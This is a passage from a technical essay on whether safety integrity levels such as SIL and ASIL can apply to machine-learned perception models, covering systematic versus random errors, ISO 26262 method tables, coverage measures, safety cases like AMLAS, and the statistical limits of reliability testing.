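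The calculation is less reliable at higher levels. For SIL 4, the limit is 0.0001. With the same division of the budget, α could be at most 0.000025, and the threshold would have to lie about four standard deviations above the left mean. A sample of 100 objects will almost never include one that far out, so the result would depend on the assumption that the bell curve still fits there. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because they assume that they know the true model, an assumption that developers of a real system would have to justify.

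### The case for systematic errors

The left/right classifier also shows why it is wrong to call these errors random. Once the developers have fixed the threshold, the rule is deterministic and only the incoming objects vary. An object that measures 12.3 gets the answer "right" every time, in every copy of the device.

The same holds for the frozen pedestrian detector, which returns the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same image. Burton treats the model's errors as a separate category from hardware faults and software bugs, but his account supports this point. In his model, insufficiencies in the network lead to errors when certain inputs uncover them. The probability of failure is then the total probability of those inputs:

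P(failure) = Σ P(i), over all inputs i for which the output breaks a safety requirement

where P(i) is the probability of meeting input i within the approved operating conditions. The network determines which inputs are in the sum. The street determines their probabilities.

A learned model's failure rate therefore depends on where it is used. Suppose the detector misses a group of people who make up one encounter in 10,000 in one town and one in 500 in another, which has a large rehabilitation hospital. The rate of these misses is 20 times as high in the second town, even though the model in every car has identical parameters. The National Academies committee reports that the same problem often arises in medicine, when developers train an imaging system on patients at a university hospital and then deploy it among military veterans or people in rural areas.

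Braband and Schäbe could reply that camera noise alone makes every image different, and the school bus example shows that a tiny difference can change the network's answer. If a programmer confuses bar with kilopascals, anyone can state when the program will fail, but the network fails on a scattered set of pixel patterns that nobody can describe. Treating its misses as random may be the only practical way to talk about them.

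It makes sense to measure how often a neural network fails, but its failures aren't random in the way hardware failures are. Relay contacts can weld shut at unpredictable times, so engineers can install two. If each fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. But two computers that run the same network on the same camera image will miss the same person. Successive images of one pedestrian are also so similar that a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely. An engineer who enters the network's error rate into a hardware calculation may therefore multiply the probabilities of failures that are not independent and get a figure that is far too low.

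Braband and Schäbe accept that part of the problem is systematic. They use four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The usual statistics are nearly identical for all four, but one follows a curve although the fitted model is a straight line, and others each contain a single point that distorts the fit. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the model must have the right form, that the training data must be representative, and that developers must be able to detect outliers. If developers cannot show these things, they write, the model may have systematic flaws, and the probability α + 2γ does not cover such flaws.

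### What each reading does to the level

If the errors are random, the level sets a maximum failure rate for the model. This leaves less of the system's allowed failure rate for the hardware, and developers have to estimate the model's failure rate by testing. It also changes the meaning of a software level, which has no failure rate in IEC 61508.

If the errors are systematic, the level keeps its usual meaning. Developers apply the methods that the standard lists for it and allocate none of the failure budget to the network. ISO/IEC favour this course and extend the catalogue of measures against systematic failures to suit AI. But IEC 61508 gives no rate for systematic failures because good methods are supposed to make the remaining ones negligible, and nobody expects that of a pedestrian detector. Its developers know that it misses people and roughly how often. If the level does not account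 for this rate, they could claim SIL 3 for a network that misses one person in 50.

It is better to combine the two. The errors are systematic, so developers should find and remove their causes, and should not expect a second copy of the network to help. But enough errors will remain that someone also has to count them against the target for the whole function under stated operating conditions. They can do this with an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448, without classifying the errors as hardware failures. The criterion would have to be stricter for functions on which more risk depends, and the purpose of an integrity level is to set that strictness.

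### How much a measured failure rate leaves out

Counting failures is useful only if the count is close to what will happen on the road. Burton and Herd identify three sources of doubt about this. The first is the input space and the task, because streets and the concept of a pedestrian are both complex. The second is the data, which may be incomplete or wrongly labelled. The third is the model, whose structure may be too simple for the task or so flexible that it fits noise. All three can cause functional insufficiencies, and they also weaken the argument that the insufficiencies are rare enough.

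Burton and Herd judge how serious a doubt is on a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow. At level 1, the outcome varies by chance, but in a known way. At level 2, people have limited belief in the probability, which a confidence interval can express. Level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant. At level 4, people cannot assume they understand the structure that produces the outcomes.

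For the left/right classifier, the error probability α belongs to level 1, and the allowance γ for a limited sample belongs to level 2. Level 3 covers whether the 100 objects are typical of those the device will encounter, and level 4 covers whether X follows a normal distribution. Braband and Schäbe's budget has terms only for levels 1 and 2.

For a pedestrian detector, the greatest doubts are at levels 3 and 4. Burton and Herd place the incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian at level 4, and say it could mean ignorance of relevant characteristics of pedestrians or their surroundings. More test images of the same sort would narrow the confidence interval without reducing this ignorance. They recommend simplifying the requirement, restricting the car's operating environment, and continuing to collect observations after release. They also accept that a convincing safety argument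 may be impossible for some systems unless the operating conditions are restricted.

### The rare case and the average

National Academies experts attribute part of the difficulty to a divide between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. They found that the two groups hardly interact, and they call the need to reconcile the groups' methods, standards and cultures their most important finding. In their account, machine-learning researchers look for general solutions that work in many environments and let the training data define those environments. These researchers also appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks. Safety engineers start from defined operating conditions and are sceptical of AI models.

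Researchers and safety engineers can also disagree about whether the same test result is good. Training normally minimises the average error, which allows poor performance in rare cases in exchange for better performance in common ones. Suppose a test contains 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, 200 of them with wheelchair users at night. The network misses 50 of those 200 and 49 of the other 9,800. A researcher might be pleased that it missed fewer than 1 per cent of all pedestrians, but a safety engineer could not accept that it missed one in four wheelchair users at night.

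The National Academies committee proposes dividing the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios. For each scenario, engineers would set an accuracy target, with stricter targets where errors could do more harm. They would also specify how much training data they need and how it should vary. A separate team would collect the test data. This would give the network something closer to a specification than a set of labelled images.

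Stating the requirement as a maximum miss rate would also change what counts as a failure of the network. If the network may miss no more than one wheelchair user in 1,000 at night, a network that misses one in 2,000 meets the requirement, and no single miss violates it. A miss that leads to a collision is still a failure of the car. The team that designs the rest of the car therefore has to plan for misses even when the network meets its requirement. The committee says more generally that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that the design of the whole system has to allow for that.

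A catalogue of scenarios leaves out whatever nobody has thought of, so the network needs some way to detect unfamiliar objects. Engineers can test this detection only with unfamiliar objects they have collected, and the committee finds that nobody can check before deployment whether those are typical of the ones that will appear in operation. It therefore calls for an outer loop, in which engineers collect novel cases from operation and retrain the network on them.

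### Hand-written perception code

A defender of the existing standards may object that incomplete specifications are not new. Engineers wrote perception software by hand before they used neural networks, and they had no complete definition of an obstacle either. For example, an engineer might program an emergency brake to ignore stationary radar reflections so that the car doesn't brake for every sign and bridge. The brake would then also ignore a broken-down lorry, and the car would hit it because the specification was incomplete, even though the code was correct.

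The history of ISO 21448 supports this objection. Burton and Herd note that safety problems with driver assistance systems motivated the standard, and its concepts do not depend on machine learning. They describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the system, its interactions and its surroundings, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. All of these can occur with hand-written software too. The specification is therefore incomplete because of the task, and rejecting learned models for that reason alone would be unfair.

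But the two kinds of software differ in what a reviewer can do about the gap. Someone wrote down the rule about stationary reflections, so a colleague can read it, think of the broken-down lorry, and ask for a change before the car is on the road. Testers can also check that the code follows the rule, which is the step software integrity levels were designed to control. A network has no such written rule, and the National Academies committee considers it impossible to inspect the inside of a large network for gaps in its coverage. Reviewers have to search for the lorry among the training images or wait for a test to reveal the problem.

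Some learned models have a complete specification. ISO/IEC distinguish tasks with a known scientific relationship between inputs and outputs from tasks without one, and hold that developers can show that a model for the first kind of task is compatible with safety requirements. For example, a network might replace a slow calculation of a train's stopping distance from its speed, weight and the gradient. Engineers can work out the right answer for any input and decide in advance how large an error they will tolerate. If the network gives a distance 100 metres too short, it has failed in the ordinary sense of IEC 61508.

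## Required development methods and the safety case as a substitute

The integrity level of safety-related software determines which methods its developers use to specify, write, check and test it. They do not usually have to measure how often it fails. Failure is clearly defined for a network that calculates stopping distances, but its developers could not give it a SIL in the usual way unless they could also apply those methods.

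### How a level selects methods

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, has tables that grade methods for each ASIL. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reproduces the error-handling table from the 2011 edition. In the table, "++" means "highly recommended", "+" means "recommended", and "o" means no recommendation for or against.

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
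|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Static recovery means, for example, repeating a calculation or returning to a saved state. Graceful degradation means giving up less important functions to protect the important ones. Independent parallel redundancy can mean running dissimilar software on each of several parallel paths. None of the four methods is highly recommended at ASIL B. Two of them become highly recommended if the emergency brake moves to a driverless shuttle and its ASIL rises to D.

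According to Salay and Czarnecki, such tables are based on the principle that developers who work with enough rigour can reduce the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The ASIL indicates how much rigour is enough. Coding guidelines help prevent faults, verification and testing help find them, and the methods in the table above stop the remaining faults from causing failures.

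### Which methods work for a learned model

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software methods in their 2017 analysis of ISO 26262. Of these, 34 apply to software units, the smallest pieces that developers design and test separately. A learned model would normally be a unit, but about 40 per cent of the 34 methods did not apply to machine learning.

Salay and Czarnecki later counted 83 methods. The difference of eight equals the number of coding guidelines, which the earlier count probably left out. They went through the standard table by table and reached these verdicts on the methods that matter most for a learned model:

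| Group of methods | Number | Can developers use them for a learned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding guidelines | 8 | Not directly, though some could make a model easier to interpret |
| Notations for unit design | 4 | Yes; engineers already use layer diagrams and formulas |
| Design principles for units | 10 | No |
| Verification of units | 8 | Mostly only if people can interpret the model or new tools mature |
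| Unit testing | 5 | Mostly; comparing a design model with its code does not apply |
| Deriving test cases | 4 | Yes, as far as a partial specification exists |
| Structural coverage | 3 | Not directly, but researchers have proposed substitutes |
| Error detection and handling | 10 | Yes, though some checks need a partial specification |

The ten design principles include limiting the use of pointers, avoiding recursion and giving each subprogram one entry and one exit. They are sensible advice for writing C but have no meaning for trained parameters. Together with the three coverage measures and the comparison of model and code, they make up 14 of the 34 unit-level methods, or 41 per cent, which is close to the earlier estimate.

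A simple count treats every method as equally important. Salay and Czarnecki therefore also calculated a weighted score for verification and testing methods, to show how much two obstacles matter: the lack of a specification, and a model that people cannot interpret. For each ASIL a, the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m) R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where both sums run over all methods m of one type. R(m, a) is 2 if the method is highly recommended at that ASIL and 1 if it is recommended. C(m) is 1 if developers can still use the method and 0 if they cannot. The error-handling table can illustrate the weighting. At ASIL D its four methods have weights 1, 2, 2 and 1, so losing only parallel redundancy would give a score of 4/6, or 0.67. Averaged over the four ASILs, the scores for verification and testing are:

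| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The stopping-distance network belongs in the bottom row. Its developers could use nearly all the testing methods but only about a quarter of the verification methods, by weight. The pedestrian detector has both problems, and Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination. Any method that fails in either row must also fail for the detector, so the detector can score at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

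The weights given to the methods are somewhat arbitrary, since nobody has shown that a highly recommended method is worth exactly two recommended ones. But it is clear enough that the main loss is review, since reviewers cannot read a neural network and compare it with its requirements.

### Adapting the methods

Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard describe the intent of its methods instead of details tied to one style of programming. Some of the design principles, for instance, exist to keep code simple and readable. Salay and Czarnecki propose a rule with the same purpose for learned models, under which developers would choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job and would have to justify anything harder to interpret.

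The proposals cover only learned models that form one component of a designed system, not end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into steering or braking commands.

Before training a model, the team would have to decide whether an ordinary program could acceptably meet the safety requirement and, if so, write that program instead. Salay and Czarnecki think engineers could fully specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and program it using radar or laser sensors, but could not do the same for detecting pedestrians. The rule awkwardly favours learned models for tasks without a complete specification, where they are hardest to check. It discourages them where they are easiest to check, so the developers of the stopping-distance network would have to show that the ordinary calculation was unacceptably slow.

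When a complete specification is impossible, developers would write the strongest partial one they can. It might include a sufficient condition, such as that anything standing upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is a pedestrian, and a necessary condition, such as that pedestrians are less than eight feet tall. Developers could also state invariants by listing changes to an image that should not affect the answer, such as shifting it one pixel to the right or adding snow. They could use these statements to generate test images and to check the network's output while the car is driving.

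Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge a difficulty with this, which they call the grounding problem. A program that checks whether an object has two legs must first recognise a leg, and nobody can fully specify a leg either. The height rule is more promising, provided the car can measure height without using the same network.

Other proposed requirements would have developers specify what the data set must contain, with better coverage of riskier inputs, and check the finished data set against that specification. Developers would also have to find out why the network passed a test. A network might find every pedestrian in the test images because they all stand on pavements, and then miss one in the middle of the road.

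Even an adapted standard would conflict with normal practice in machine learning. Salay and Czarnecki point out that, at every ASIL, developers must carefully assess each failed unit test. The network that missed 99 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters would therefore give its developers 99 failures to investigate. Programmers can correct conventional code for any input known to cause an error, but retraining the network to fix some of its failures could cause others.

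Salay and Czarnecki would replace many of the methods, but they do not grade their new requirements by ASIL, and that grading is what makes the tables part of an integrity level. The requirements to collect data, analyse its uncertainties and justify the choice of model are the same at ASIL A and ASIL D. They say that the acceptable error rate should depend on the ASIL, but not what the rate should be.

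### Structural coverage of a small network

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of statements the tests have run, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes they have produced. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's result by itself. Suppose ordinary software applies the brakes if the detector's score is high and the time to collision is short. Three tests are enough for MC/DC, one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC only at ASIL D.

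These measures are almost useless for the program that runs a typical neural network. The program is mainly a loop that multiplies numbers by parameters, adds the results and replaces negative sums with zero. A single photograph of an empty road produces many sums, some positive and some negative, so it can exercise every statement and both branches. Exercising both branches also satisfies MC/DC, because the decision has only one condition. The developers can therefore reach full coverage with one test, without testing the network on an image of a pedestrian.

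Researchers have proposed measures designed for networks. One is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that become active in at least one test. A toy network with two neurons shows why this may not help much. Its inputs are the speed v at which the car approaches an obstacle, in metres per second, and the distance d to the obstacle, in metres. The car should brake if it would hit the obstacle within two seconds, so the correct rule is to brake when d is less than 2v. The network calculates

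h₁ = max(0, 2v − d)

h₂ = max(0, v − 20)

and brakes if h₁ − 3h₂ is greater than zero. A neuron is active when its value is above zero.

| v | d | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 3h₂ | Network's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 32 | 1 | 29 | Brake | Brake |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Do not brake | Do not brake |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Brake | Brake |
| 25 | 60 | 0 | 5 | −15 | Do not brake | Do not brake |
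| 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | −10 | Do not brake | Brake |

The test at 21 metres per second activates both neurons, so it achieves full neuron coverage by itself. Adding the next three tests covers every combination of active and inactive neurons, and the network makes the right decision each time. Yet at 30 metres per second, the network does not brake for an obstacle 40 metres away, which the car will hit in 1.3 seconds. This case activates the same two neurons as the test at 21 metres per second, so a tester who looked only at which neurons were active would see no reason to try it.

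The fault is the number 3, which makes h₂ count too heavily at high speed. Hand-written code can also contain a wrong number that tests with full coverage miss. But coverage is still useful there, because if no test runs a particular branch, either a test is missing or the branch serves no requirement, and the programmer can read the code to find out which. An inactive neuron can't be interpreted this way, because nobody put it there to meet a particular requirement.

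Testers could instead require tests of every combination of active neurons. The toy network has four combinations, but 100 neurons could have about 10³⁰, far more than anyone could test. Coverage of the operating conditions is more informative, because developers can see from a gap such as "no wheelchair users in the rain" which images to collect.

### Practitioners' views

Engineers in the car industry had similar doubts about coverage. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops with Swedish industry partners, including the Volvo companies. Participants asked what complete test coverage would mean for a deep neural network and how much coverage would be enough. They also asked whether a network is a software unit or a component under ISO 26262, whether they could treat its misclassifications as hardware failures, and which accuracy measures to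 put in its requirements. The workshops did not settle these questions.

Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in July and August 2017, of whom 20 worked mainly in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine agreed that their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate features that rely on machine learning, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. The respondents considered simulated test cases the most promising solution and probabilistic methods the least promising, although Braband and Schäbe's later proposal relies on probabilities.

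The survey is weak evidence about the industry as a whole because Borg and colleagues recruited respondents through their own network and LinkedIn, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning. It is also old, and answers about preparedness may well be different now. The open questions from the workshops are less dated because they follow from the wording of the standard.

Borg and colleagues concluded that new standards would probably be needed to bridge the gap between ISO 26262 and machine learning. Salay and Czarnecki's table-by-table review partly supports this, suggesting that the design principles need to be replaced but that testing and fault tolerance only need to be adapted. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles, but CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, notes that it does not define how AI systems should achieve an ASIL.

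### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 appears to go further than ISO 26262 and advise against AI by name. Table A.2 in the 2010 edition of its software part lists techniques for designing a software architecture, and marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as NR ("not recommended") at SIL 2 to 4. Developers can still use such a technique if they explain why in their safety planning and the assessor agrees.

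An assessor could take the entry to rule out learned models in any function at SIL 2 or above, unless the developers make a special case. The explanation in Part 7 of the standard gives this reading some support. As Braband and Schäbe quote it, the explanation describes AI whose rules might come directly from the specifications, so that engineers can check them against those specifications. That sounds like an expert system with written rules. If the standard advises against even this kind of AI, it would be odd to accept a network whose rules nobody can read.

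Braband and Schäbe read the entry more narrowly. Part 7 describes AI that forecasts and corrects faults and supports maintenance and supervision. The next entry in Table A.2 is dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. It is also not recommended at SIL 2 to 4. Braband and Schäbe conclude that both entries concern reactions to faults in the control system, so the AI entry does not apply to a learned model that performs the control function itself.

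Suppose a pressure transmitter fails and a network estimates the missing reading from temperatures and flow rates. This is fault correction, which the table lists as not recommended at SIL 2. A network that detects pedestrians in camera images is performing its normal function, not correcting a fault, even if it has the same structure and training.

The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it fits the likely reason for the entry less well, because Braband and Schäbe themselves say that using AI to react to faults would make the control system unpredictable. A learned model in the main function could do the same. They answer that the model's behaviour must be statistically predictable, so the argument again depends on error rates and representative data.

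The narrow reading removes one objection to learned models, but developers must still deal with the other tables in IEC 61508, including those that call for inspection and structural tests. An annex to TR 5469 reviews these tables for AI, and the third edition of IEC 61508 may change the wording of the entry.

### Does more rigour lead to fewer failures?

Salay and Czarnecki state the principle behind the method tables without testing it, and evidence for it is surprisingly thin even for ordinary code.

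The best evidence for prescribed methods comes from civil aviation. Airliners have depended on software with high integrity levels for decades, and investigators have attributed hardly any fatal accidents to code that departed from its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software followed its design when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. The most serious software mistakes were in the requirements and the hazard assessment. Still, it is hard to credit the prescribed methods alone for aviation's good record, because airliners also have redundant equipment and trained pilots, and manufacturers change the software slowly.

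Two examples suggest otherwise. Bishop's safety-related program complied with SIL 1, but its estimated failure rate was far above the SIL 1 limit. In 2001, the British analysts A. German and G. Mooney reported that a re-examination of certified software from the C-130J military transport aircraft found no significant difference in remaining defects between level A and level B code.

The C-130J comparison is limited because level B already includes nearly all the objectives for level A. Level A mainly adds MC/DC and more independent checking. The result raises doubts about the value of those additions, but provides little evidence about the difference between level A and level D, which has far fewer objectives.

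Bishop's example is also less damaging than it first appears. His team clearly removed many faults before operational testing began, though they could not tell from the list of methods how many remained. More rigour probably reduces failures in ordinary code, but nobody can infer a failure rate from the number of methods a team used.

This evidence is hard to apply to learned models. Aviation's record mainly supports methods that check code against written requirements, and the pedestrian detector has no written requirements detailed enough for that. Careful labelling and a separate test team should reduce its errors too, but no industry has decades of experience to show by how much.

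### A safety case in place of a method list

Developers who cannot follow the prescribed methods could instead rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. ISO 26262 already requires a safety case, but Salay and Czarnecki describe its main purpose as showing that developers followed the standard's steps with enough rigour. Supporters of using a safety case as a substitute want developers to choose evidence that suits the technology and to argue that it is sufficient.

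*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York. It has six stages, each with a template for part of the safety argument. The templates divide a general claim, such as "the component satisfies its safety requirements", into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. Developers must also write down their assumptions and the conditions under which the claims hold. AMLAS is designed for models that developers train on labelled data before use, not for large language models.

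Paterson and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS with a detector for stop signs. The same stages would work as follows for the pedestrian detector.

The team first decides what the car needs from the component, whatever technology the component uses. Suppose the manufacturer could accept one missed pedestrian per million kilometres and expects the car to have to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 kilometres. The car may then miss one in 1,000 of these pedestrians. To turn this into a requirement for the network, the team has to consider how many images the camera takes as the car approaches, how many detections the braking software needs, and at what distance it needs them.

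In their example, Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find a stop sign correctly in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 metres of it. The probability of reporting a sign that is not there must be below 1 per cent per image. With a camera that takes 30 images a second, the detector could still report almost 18 false signs a minute. The car would be safe only if other software compared several images before braking, and if false detections did not persist from one image to the next. A safety case makes this dependence visible, provided that somebody calculates how often false detections could occur.

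Next, the team translates the component's requirements into measures that machine-learning engineers can use. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for missed objects, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes. The detector must also reach 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

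A score of 0.90 does not by itself mean that the detector finds a sign in 95 per cent of images, so the developers have to justify translating one into the other. AMLAS includes a separate claim for this. Justifying the translation would be difficult for the pedestrian detector, because it could have a good average score and still perform poorly for wheelchair users at night. The team might need a separate requirement for each group of people and each kind of weather.

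Developers next have to show that the image data are relevant to the place where the car will operate, complete enough to cover the required conditions, accurately labelled and suitably balanced. In the stop-sign example, completeness means having images for each viable combination of conditions. The listed ranges give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 1,728 combinations, before the team removes impossible ones. Too few images showed heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones.

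Requiring balanced classes can hide gaps in the data. Some road signs, such as warnings about particular animals, were rare in the example's data, so the developers merged them into one class. If they also merged wheelchair users, people with pushchairs and people on electric unicycles into "other pedestrians", the data might look balanced while containing almost no electric unicycles. A reviewer of the safety case would have to notice that the balance requirement no longer served its purpose.

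The team then trains several networks and records why it chose their type, settings and training methods. If more than one meets the requirements on the internal test images, the team chooses between them by comparing missed pedestrians with false detections, and it must explain the trade-off it accepts.

Testers then verify the network separately, using images that the developers have not seen. These should include unusually many difficult cases, such as a partly hidden pedestrian in fog and poor light. Testers can also increase simulated fog until the network no longer meets its requirement, then check whether fog that thick is likely in operation. For some networks, they can prove mathematically that changing a given image by less than a certain amount will not alter the network's answer. But Paterson and colleagues say these proofs do not yet work for networks as large as many industrial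 ones.

In the last stage, the team checks whether the network still meets its safety requirements once it is installed in the car. A detector that did well on stored images might run too slowly on the car's computer or receive blurred images from a vibrating camera.

At any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one. For example, if verification shows that the detector misses people in glare, the developers may need to change its requirements, collect more images and retrain it.

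UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles that the safety organisation UL first published in 2020, also relies on a safety case. Braband and Schäbe say that the 2019 draft specifies what developers need to argue but not how to argue it. According to the draft, conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. The standard is intended to make assessments of a safety case's thoroughness repeatable.

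Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, concentrates on the quality of the argument. Developers look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. For the claim that the detector finds pedestrians at night, one defeater is that the night-time images may include hardly any wheelchair users. The developers could collect more images, restrict where the car may drive, or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable. Looking for defeaters is a good defence against a safety case that lists only favourable evidence, but it depends on somebody thinking of the right doubts.

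### How much evidence is enough

Method tables show developers in advance that a function at ASIL D requires more work than one at ASIL B. A safety case could easily lose this advantage. The teams for the car with a driver and the driverless shuttle would go through the same six AMLAS stages and complete the same templates, which don't require more thorough evidence for the shuttle.

A defender of AMLAS could reply that greater risk leads to stricter requirements in its first stage, and therefore to more testing. Suppose the network in the car with a driver may miss at most one pedestrian in 20, but the network in the shuttle may miss at most one in 1,000. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers need 59 independent encounters without a miss for the car and 2,995 for the shuttle.

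This reply works for test results but not for most of the other evidence. It does not settle how many labels a second person should check, how independent the verification team should be, or how long to search for defeaters. Under AMLAS, the developers justify their own answers, and a company with a release deadline has a reason to accept modest evidence as sufficient. DO-178C leaves less room for such judgments because it specifies which objectives need independent checks at each level and requires more of these checks at higher levels.

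Method lists for learned models can have the same problem. Salay and Czarnecki require "adequate coverage" of possible inputs but do not say how much is adequate at each ASIL. The weakness therefore comes from not grading the requirements by level, rather than from using a safety case.

Developers could keep the safety case and let the integrity level set its minimum depth. At ASIL B, colleagues might check a sample of the labels, while at ASIL D a separate team would relabel all the verification images and an outside assessor would search for defeaters. No one has proved that these steps would reduce missed pedestrians by a known amount, but the same is true of many methods in the existing tables. Fixing the steps in advance would at least stop a team from lowering its standard of evidence after a disappointing test. It would also let a company that sells one detector to several manufacturers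 prepare evidence for ASIL D before knowing the details of every car. Each manufacturer would still have to show that the evidence applied to its own cameras, brakes and roads.

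## Integrity levels read as failure rates

A failure rate might seem the simplest way to set how much evidence each level needs. Testers would measure how often a learned model fails and look up the matching SIL. IEC 61508 has a table that appears to allow this:

| SIL | Probability of failure per demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
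| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Low demand means the function has to act no more than once a year. The hourly rates apply to functions that have to act more often or all the time.

### A detector that misses 0.5 per cent

Suppose a factory fences off a robot and uses a camera and a neural network to stop the robot if somebody climbs over the fence, which happens less than once a year. In tests, the network misses one climber in 200, a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, which falls in the SIL 2 band.

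The function still does not meet SIL 2. The SIL 2 band applies to the whole function, from the camera lens to the switches that cut the robot's power. If the hardware fails on another 0.6 per cent of demands, the total is about 1.1 per cent, which is in the SIL 1 band. The developers must also show that the software has the systematic capability for SIL 2, and under IEC 61508 a low miss rate is not a substitute.

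There may also have been too few tests. If the network missed one climber in 200 tests, its true miss rate could be as high as 2.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

The result changes again if a car uses a network with the same miss rate to detect pedestrians. Suppose, as before, that the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 kilometres, or once every 20 hours at an average of 50 kilometres per hour. This is far more than once a year, so the hourly rates apply. Missing one pedestrian in 200 means one dangerous failure every 4,000 hours, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 25 times the SIL 1 limit. Car makers use ASILs instead of SILs, but the comparison shows that a miss rate can't be converted to a SIL without knowing how often the function has to act.

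### How long a test has to run

If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence, testers choose T so that a system exactly at the limit would pass only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Similarly, if each demand has a failure probability p, testers need about 3/p independent demands without a failure. Using the most lenient end of each band gives these test lengths:

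| SIL | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours | The same hours in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |

A manufacturer with 1,000 test cars, each driving eight hours a day, could complete the SIL 1 test in 38 days and the SIL 2 test in about a year. SIL 3 would take ten years and SIL 4 more than a century. A single failure raises the required test length from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. Retraining the network may mean starting the test again.

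The tests for low demand are harder than they look, because demands hardly ever occur in service and testers have to stage them. For SIL 4, people would have to climb the robot's fence 30,000 times, in enough different clothes, postures and lighting to represent real intruders.

Braband and Schäbe give 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours for SIL 4, which matches the table. For SIL 1 they give 3 × 10⁶ hours, ten times the 3 × 10⁵ derived here. Their SIL 1 figure would be right for the strict end of the band, 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, but using the strict end for SIL 4 would give 3 × 10⁹ hours. They take both figures from earlier work without deriving them. They conclude that this many failure-free hours are hard to accumulate in practice, so an assessor has to analyse the model itself.

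### The limits of testing

In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli reached similar conclusions about hand-written software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered systems whose probability of failure must be between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours, and found that testing to such targets would take far too long. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as developers fix faults, still required too much testing.

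Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the related point in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that engineers may be unable to demonstrate a very low failure rate even if they have achieved it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that a requirement for a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour had prompted the earlier paper. By the 3/λ rule, demonstrating such a low rate would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

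A record without failures proves little by itself. If an assessor initially considers all failure rates equally likely and then sees T hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without a failure is T/(T + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the probability of completing another 1,000 without a failure is therefore only one half. To claim a higher probability, the assessor needs other evidence that the failure rate is low.

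For a short hand-written program, that evidence might be an argument that the program has no faults. The developers of a pedestrian detector cannot make that argument, because they have usually seen the detector miss people.

These limits are severe only for very low rates. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that this helps show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Ashmore accepts that it will not be practical in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. An engineer who only follows a standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk. The argument is stronger for learned models than for most ordinary software, because learned models tend to fail often enough for testers to measure the rate.

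### From images to hazardous events

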